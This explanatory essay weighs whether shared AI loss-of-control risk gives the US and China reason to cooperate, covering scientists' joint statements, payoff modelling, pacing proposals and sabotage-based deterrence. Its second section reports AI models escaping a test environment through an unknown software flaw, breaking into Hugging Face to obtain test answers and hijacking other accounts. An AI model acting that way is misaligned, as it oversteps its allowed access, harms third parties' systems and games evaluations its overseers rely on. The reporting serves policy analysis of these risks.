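# Should shared loss-of-control risk push the US and China toward AI cooperation?

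## Why would a shared danger give rivals a reason to cooperate?

The United States and China develop nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Since 2023, a group of leading computer scientists from China and the West has argued that the two rivals share the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Such a system would threaten people in both countries, whichever one had built it, and the scientists think this gives the two governments a reason to cooperate even though they distrust each other. China hawks, who put keeping an American advantage over China ahead of cooperating with it, answer that the United States must first keep its lead, either because nobody could trust an agreement or because a Chinese lead is the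 greater danger.

The debate gained a concrete case in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to take them.

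This was loss of control only in a small and temporary sense. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model. The episode also suggests that the American and Chinese AI sectors are not sealed off from each other. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, whose guardrails got in the way, and then turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took that dependence as the main lesson.

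### The argument and its premises

The case for cooperation rests on five premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI may escape human control.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Racing makes an escape more likely.
4. Restraint by one country is not enough.
5. An agreement could leave both countries better off than a race.

The Hugging Face intrusion is good evidence that capable models can get past the barriers their developers build. It is much weaker evidence that people might be unable to regain control of such a system, which is still an extrapolation. Some of the people making it work at OpenAI, the company concerned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means making an AI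 system's aims match what its developers intend.) Pachocki's colleague Dean Ball described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond anyone's reach.

If Ball is right about that, the harm would cross borders almost by definition, because the networks do. The July incident is a weak example, in which the models also got into accounts on four other online services and used one as a relay. But OpenAI describes no damage in another country, so the claim that harm would cross borders is for now an inference from how software spreads.

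Racing matters because safety work takes time. After the intrusion, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and said this would slow its research. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to skip or delay such steps.

In an open letter the same month, staff from several AI companies wrote that competitive pressure makes it hard for any single company or country to moderate its progress, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. Their point is that restraint puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. The premise also requires that a rival who carries on could lose control of its own systems and harm the country that stopped. These two claims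 are easy to confuse, but the difference becomes clear when someone tries to quantify them.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs here are invented and only illustrate when the argument works. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. A catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by 100, whoever caused it.

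Suppose there is a 2% risk of catastrophe if either or both countries race. A country that races alone has a 98% chance of a payoff of 10 and a 2% chance of a payoff of −100, so its average payoff is 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. The other payoffs in the table are calculated the same way.

| Average payoff to a country when | Any racing brings 2% risk | Any racing brings 10% risk | One racer brings 5%, two bring 10% |
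|---|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| it races alone | 7.8 | −1 | 4.5 |
| both race | 2.9 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| it alone holds back | −0.04 | −8.2 | −3.1 |

With a 2% risk, the danger is real and shared, but both countries still race. If its rival holds back, a country gets 7.8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2.9 by racing and −0.04 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2.9 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise. The countries would need penalties or some other way to make cheating unprofitable.

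With a 10% risk, the temptation disappears. Racing alone yields −1, so a country that expects its rival to hold back wants to hold back too, and mutual restraint is stable. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, since racing yields −5.5 and holding back yields −8.2. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they think the others are about to leave. Each country needs assurance that the other will hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 3.6%, where racing alone is worth exactly 6.

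The smaller the risk of losing control, the surer a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. If the risk is 10%, it needs to think the chance of that is above about 28%. If the risk is 4%, just above the level where holding back can be the better choice at all, it needs to be about 88% sure. Governments that see less risk therefore need better ways to check on each other.

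Both of these versions assume that a second racer adds no danger, which is why joining a race that has already started is always the better choice. That assumption is doubtful, because two hurried projects create two chances of an accident and each may hurry the other. If one racer creates a 5% risk and two create a 10% risk, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the countries would hardly need a treaty. Holding back yields 6 rather than 4.5 if the rival also holds back, and −3.1 rather than −5.5 if the rival races. With these payoffs, the second racer has to add only about 2.7 percentage points of risk to make holding back the best choice in both cases.

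Two changes to the numbers do more to weaken the case for cooperation. The first is to let the governments disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 2% and the other at 10%, the less worried government races regardless, and the other, seeing this, does best to race too, as long as a second racer adds no risk. A shared danger therefore supports cooperation only if both governments believe in it and each knows that the other does. The second change is to lower the value of coming second. A hawk who thinks life under a rival's AI dominance would be a disaster will reject the value of 2 used so far. If the value is −50 instead, mutual restraint at a 10% risk is still stable, but the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back rises from 28% to about 88%. In the version where a second racer adds risk, this change also makes racing the best reply to a racer again.

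In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a conclusion close to the middle column. The paper considers a possible race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and argues that the beliefs that would make a state want to race also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, its rivals have reason to attack before it gets there, and the system is powerful enough that losing control of it would be ruinous. They also warn that the concentration of power at home would threaten liberal democracy. They say the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and that cooperation is both preferable and feasible. Because the dangers they describe include a great-power war, their argument doesn't rest on loss of control alone. But it requires governments to take the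 danger as seriously as the military advantage, and a leader can easily believe in the advantage while putting the risk at 2%.

### What the scientists have asked for

Scientists make this case most prominently through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings whose participants issue joint statements. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

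AI scientists from China and the West met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In their joint statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They mostly proposed domestic regulation: registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits, and red lines that, if crossed, would require developers to shut down a system and all its copies. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They proposed little more than a "coordination process" at the international level.

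IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing that March, names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its designers and regulators about any of this. It compares the task to the scientific and governmental coordination that helped avert nuclear war. It also proposes enforcing the red lines by giving countries access to global markets only if their domestic rules pass an international audit. About two years later, the Hugging Face intrusion came close to the line on cyberattacks, though whether the damage was serious enough to cross it is debatable.

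The clearest claim that rivals can cooperate on AI safety comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September. It asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". It called for emergency preparedness agreements between national safety authorities, a requirement that developers make a convincing safety case before deploying the most capable models, and independently funded research into verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word. With these proposals, the scientists turned to the problem of assurance described in the worked example.

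Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier texts placed the risk largely in the future, while the Shanghai statement of July 2025 held that some existing systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose head signed the statement. The statement called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

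The signatories of the April 2026 London statement again urged states to recognise a "common threat" and named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility, but the threat was now the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities to terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They therefore proposed testing before release, delayed release for models above agreed thresholds of hacking ability, identity checks for users of the most dangerous capabilities, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The statement mentions loss of control near the end, among the "broader set of risks ahead".

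The signatories justified the new order of priorities by urgency, but it probably also makes their request easier to accept. A government can want to keep state-grade hacking tools from terrorists without having a view on whether AI could escape its makers, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains an advantage over the other by letting terrorists have them. But agreement on this threat does not settle the harder question of whether the two states would restrain their own most advanced projects. The Hugging Face intrusion, three months later, did not fit neatly into the categories because it was a serious AI-enabled cyberattack with no malicious person behind it.

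### The signatories and their reasons

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bengio, Russell and Yao as signatories of all four statements from 2023 to 2025. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, signed at Ditchley Park and Shanghai but not at Beijing or Venice. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang among the signatories and does not mention Tegmark.

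Bengio and Russell both put the burden of proof on developers. Bengio said at Ditchley Park that developers should "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" a system. Russell was blunter, saying that developers who cannot meet that burden "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio also valued the Beijing meeting because, he said in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, it brought Chinese and Western experts together on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

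Yao worries about intelligence itself, and in Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he pointed to the argument that AI smarter than people would be difficult to control. At Ditchley Park he had stressed the need to "work together as a global community". Tegmark makes the strongest claim. *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to a proposal that democracies should win a decisive lead, calls the contest "not an arms race but a suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes it. That amounts to setting the risk in the worked example far above 10%. Few governments have accepted his estimate, though anyone who does hardly needs the rest of the argument for cooperation.

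### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Safety advocates also object to the language of an arms race. Russell told Yicai Global, in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to be first to superintelligent machines, so that developers could concentrate on keeping control. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of a race is a risk even without an actual race, because it encourages developers and states to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation look naive. Ó hÉigeartaigh later signed the Shanghai statement.

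In a stag hunt, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A politician who persuades the public that the rival is racing flat out can therefore make racing the best choice, even if the claim is false. The rival then sees the country racing and has reason to race too. Rhetoric doesn't have this effect outside a stag hunt. Whatever anyone says, both sides race if the risk is 2%, and both should hold back if a second racer adds enough danger. The criticism of this rhetoric is also much weaker if the rival really is racing, because the claim is then accurate and a government would be mistaken to ignore it. Critics therefore need evidence about what China is actually doing, in addition to their argument about rhetoric.

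### What influence can anyone show?

IDAIS is a form of Track II dialogue: talks between experts or former officials who do not bind their governments. The model is the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West from 1957 onwards. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. (Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.)

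Other channels between the two countries are narrower. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It draws more on former officials and security specialists than IDAIS does, and it concentrates on military uses of AI, where the fear is an accident or a misread signal in a crisis rather than a system that nobody can switch off. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has taken part in the Brookings talks and also signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. On biosecurity, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement after a meeting in Beijing in November 2025, asking for more cooperation against the misuse of modern bioscience by non-state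 actors. The IDAIS scientists made a similar request in London five months later.

The participants can show that they had access to people in government. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Around the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another signatory, met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and separately a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with them, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

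The scientists' influence on policy is harder to establish. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to forestall loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts this as a sign of willingness to coordinate. The speech could reflect the scientists' influence, but Chinese officials could also have drawn their own conclusions from the technology or had something else in mind. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, noted that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, and found it unclear whether China's leaders use the term in the same sense as the scientists.

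## Why do others put the American lead first?

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China before cooperating with it give three reasons, which are often conflated in public debate. Some think there is little risk of losing control of AI. Others acknowledge the risk but think a Chinese lead would be worse. Still others, including some who worry a great deal about loss of control, think a lead gives a careful developer time to make its systems safe.

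Some people doubt the scientists' premise that sufficiently capable AI may escape human control. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" and named Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk. President Trump is close to this position. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he was still calling AI fears a "hoax" in September 2026, though he also told the UN General Assembly that his government would be "very careful".

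People who think a Chinese lead is worse can accept that AI might escape human control. They deny that an agreement could leave the United States better off than a race, usually because they expect China to cheat and pull ahead. In the worked example, they are the hawks who value second place at −50 instead of 2. David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, made this kind of case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He agreed that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had underscored AI's risks as well as its opportunities, but still argued that America must win the race (Feith, 2026).

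Some people who put the American lead first think restraint by one country can be enough, because a country that is well ahead can slow down for a while without any promise from its rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known proponent of this view, though he also thinks a Chinese lead would be very dangerous in itself.

### Racing as national policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for a national effort in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated growth in compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He argued that such systems could do AI research themselves, compressing perhaps a decade of progress into a year, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought security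 at American laboratories was too weak to stop China from stealing their key secrets, so he expected the US government to take over the work.

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously. He thought the most dangerous period would be when AI was improving itself, and that a country with a rival only months behind would have no room to slow down then. A lead of a year or two would provide that room. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful, because a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military and economic dominance was at stake. Either side could break out of the agreement, and a small head start might then become permanent. He preferred that the United States negotiate from strength and offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects.

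This is a serious objection to the scientists, because the more powerful their evidence makes AI look, the more a state has to gain by cheating. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and Aschenbrenner's plan does not guarantee that.

As its top recommendation in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission attached no safety condition. It also assumed there was a race to AGI to be won, but whether there is one depends on what China is doing.

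Much of Congress's later activity has concerned chips. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He accused the Chinese Communist Party of seeking "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies, a goal that leaves little room for negotiation.

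In 2025 the Trump administration described AI development as a race. A January executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in Paris the next month Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July and titled *Winning the Race*, proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan also included research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration treated safety as something the United States could work on while racing, and the plan did not suggest that safety might require an arrangement with China.

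### Amodei's route from entente to pacing

Amodei set out his "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to apply pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

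Tegmark's reply, *The Hopium Wars*, challenged the assumption that the winner would control what it built. He argued that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be racing towards a system that nobody controlled, whatever its intentions. He proposed that the United States and China each set binding safety standards at home, allow AI tools that people can control, and then press other countries to do the same. Neither government would need to trust the other at first, because neither wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. Tegmark is right that a lead is worthless to a country that cannot control its own systems. Whether the entente fails for that reason depends on whether its lead lasts long enough to solve the control problem.

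In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei explained how he thought an American lead would help. If the United States was two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were evenly matched, neither could take that time without falling behind. The United States could gain such a lead by speeding up or by holding China back. Speeding up would leave less time for caution, so he favoured limits on chip exports, which widen the gap without making American developers hurry. He admitted that this approach might be futile.

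He was sceptical of an agreement with China, though he thought the United States should try for one. He said American companies all answer to the same law, while the United States and China live in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He imagined treaties might make things 10% safer, and thought only compelling evidence of a threat to both countries could achieve more. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their "number one task".

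By September 2026 he thought the evidence had changed enough to justify slowing down, though not stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and he took the Hugging Face intrusion as a warning. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

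1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

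Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, which makes a promise to slow down easier to check but doesn't itself slow anything. The limits on progress depend on other companies and come with a condition about China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's argument that democracies can slow only as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows. Beyond that point, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this "would pose grave danger", because those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if they succeeded, would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

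In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one. According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the wait would initially last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks.

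These steps are small. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60–90 day wait for every model improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the postponed training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates come from an uncertain model, but their order of magnitude is hard to dispute, because a company that waits two weeks has not slowed down by much more than two weeks.

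Lifland's larger objection is that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than that, the United States cannot get the time he wants within the limit he sets unless it widens the lead or China also slows down. His plan may therefore depend on coordination with China, even though he puts it last.

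### Can the United States slow down and keep its lead?

This is why Amodei still supports chip limits alongside coordination. In his November essay, he wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei backs three bills on chips and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, agrees. He thinks the real American edge is having about nine times China's AI compute, and that this will matter more as AI takes over research, because more compute will mean more AI researchers. If he is right, the United States could give up a few months of its lead and keep its main advantage, provided the chip limits hold.

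Others doubt that the United States can slow down safely. Leavy (2026) states his objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point to a domestic problem. If one major American developer refuses to slow down, the world still faces almost as much risk, and the companies may need the government's help to coordinate without breaking competition law. Trump had indicated that he was not interested. A national lead does not give more time for safety if American companies use it to race each other.

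There is also a question of motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's essay says that pacing could work without companies sacrificing "commercial advantage". The conflict of interest is a good reason for outsiders to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are wrong. A company in Anthropic's position could also have kept quiet and stayed ahead.

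The chip limits create a more serious difficulty for cooperation. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A lead large enough to make the United States feel safe may also make China more dangerous. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a report suggesting that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development.

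Some critics think the lead matters less than its supporters assume. Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip limits, and in the other, China is close to the frontier because they did not. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Anthropic assumes new capabilities will reach the battlefield almost immediately, and that people have been calling AGI two years away since 2017. Bauschard adds that drones require factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as good models. If better AI is slow to increase military power, coming second matters less and hawks have less reason to reject restraint.

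### Altman, Hassabis and the Security Council

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also moved towards cooperation, though less than his recent speeches might suggest. In a *Washington Post* article of July 2024, he described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI and called for a US-led coalition to ensure that democratic AI prevailed. Even then he wanted a continuing dialogue with China. Two years later he proposed a forum that would set safety standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United States would still lead the forum, and the offer of access in return for compliance resembles the incentive Amodei proposed.

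The change was clearer on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four speakers: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the council that competing countries sometimes "still come together for shared interests" and that this must be one of those times. He warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them.

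Amodei made similar requests. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control. Neither man asked the council to make their companies stop. Both said they would slow down on their own if safety required it, but both companies had released new models in the week or so since the two men first called for pacing.

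The US government rejected the request. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. By then, the heads of two leading American AI companies were more worried about the race than the US government was.

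Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was not among the speakers, but he has called for international coordination for longer and more consistently than Altman. In February 2025 he proposed an international research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. Axios reported that he also backed Amodei's September call. His condition at Davos implicitly includes China, and a pause that everyone joins is much easier to support than an American slowdown while China carries on.

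### Deterrence without trust

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

1. One state makes a bid for AI dominance, for example by letting AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement.
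2. Its rivals see a threat either way. If the project succeeds, they are at its mercy, and if its makers lose control, everyone may suffer.
3. The rivals therefore sabotage it. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on the data centres, and as a last resort bomb them.
4. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt.

The paper argues that the great powers are already close to this position, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. This is also why it opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which China would notice and respond to.

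MAIM removes the reward for racing alone. With the payoffs in the worked example and a 2% risk of catastrophe, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage passes about 31%. This assumes that a sabotaged racer gets a payoff of 2, the same as a country left behind. Neither side has to believe the other's promises or agree with the other about the risk of losing control.

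But deterrence requires each side to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack because it mistook ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. This objection is stronger if AI now drives much of its own improvement, as Amodei reports, because satellites can detect a new data centre but not what the AI inside it is working on. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information or an exact threshold. States can spy on each other's projects and treat the full automation of AI research as the point at which to act.

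The risk of escalation is a harder objection to answer. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that cyberattacks might only delay a determined state, while bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The original MAIM paper suggests reducing this danger by spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, starting with the least violent, and by building data centres away from cities. These measures would help, but they require the two governments to talk and to agree to some extent on what counts as a dangerous project. A version of MAIM stable enough to rely on would need some of the same communication and monitoring as a treaty.

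### What do Americans want?

A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, suggests that the public does not share its government's enthusiasm for speed. Of the 3,128 American adults surveyed in April and May 2025, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

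This is weak evidence that people support cooperating with China. The question combined loss of control with everyday concerns such as data security, and it mentioned neither China nor an agreement. Slower development is also easier to accept than falling behind a rival. To learn how many people would accept falling behind, a pollster would have to ask two similar groups about an agreement with China and tell only one of them that the United States might lose its lead.

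## Does China share the concern, and is it racing to AGI?

A shared danger gives two governments a reason to cooperate only if both believe in it. Xi Jinping has told President Trump twice since September 2026 that people must keep control of AI. But Chinese rules require much less than his speeches imply, and Chinese companies have published little about how they would control a very capable system.

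### What Chinese leaders say

In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for keeping AI under human control and opposes technological monopolies and blocs that hold back other countries' AI. Beijing has therefore linked safety to access to technology since human control first became part of its AI diplomacy.

In January 2025 one of China's seven top officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Its safety proposals include risk assessments, emergency response, tests whose results other countries would accept, and a global system for sharing threat information. Concordia AI was unsure how much the plan would achieve, because it appeared under the conference's name rather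 than the central government's and nobody had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

Xi addressed the same conference in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he stressed that AI must always be under human control. In the same point, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Beijing often makes about American chip controls. In September he told Trump at the White House that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should maintain human control over it, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He repeated the point about control when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

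Xi may not mean quite what the IDAIS scientists mean by "controllability". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, pointed out that the term in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi's July speech, the party's top theory journal published an essay that seemed to widen the meaning of human control to include preserving human judgment and power. But Arcesati saw Xi's distinction between risks inherent in AI and secondary risks as one sign of concern about the models themselves.

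Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, but pay more attention to it now that those models are near the frontier. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about the cause, China will probably adopt stricter rules as its models improve, which outsiders can check.

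### What the rules require

China's most important political meeting of 2024 made oversight of AI safety a national priority and classed it with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In September 2024, the national standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework includes frontier risks. One is AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people, which is very close to what the IDAIS scientists fear. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, and a third version came out in September 2026.

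The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as useful evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks, and a possible preview of technical standards or regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the internet regulator has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that academic debate seems to have limited influence on policy.

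Those binding rules mostly aim to keep politically sensitive material out of AI answers, rather than to prevent loss of control. They require companies to put many public AI services through a security assessment and register their algorithms. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) therefore predicts that proposals about loss of control will win little support in Beijing, and that joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

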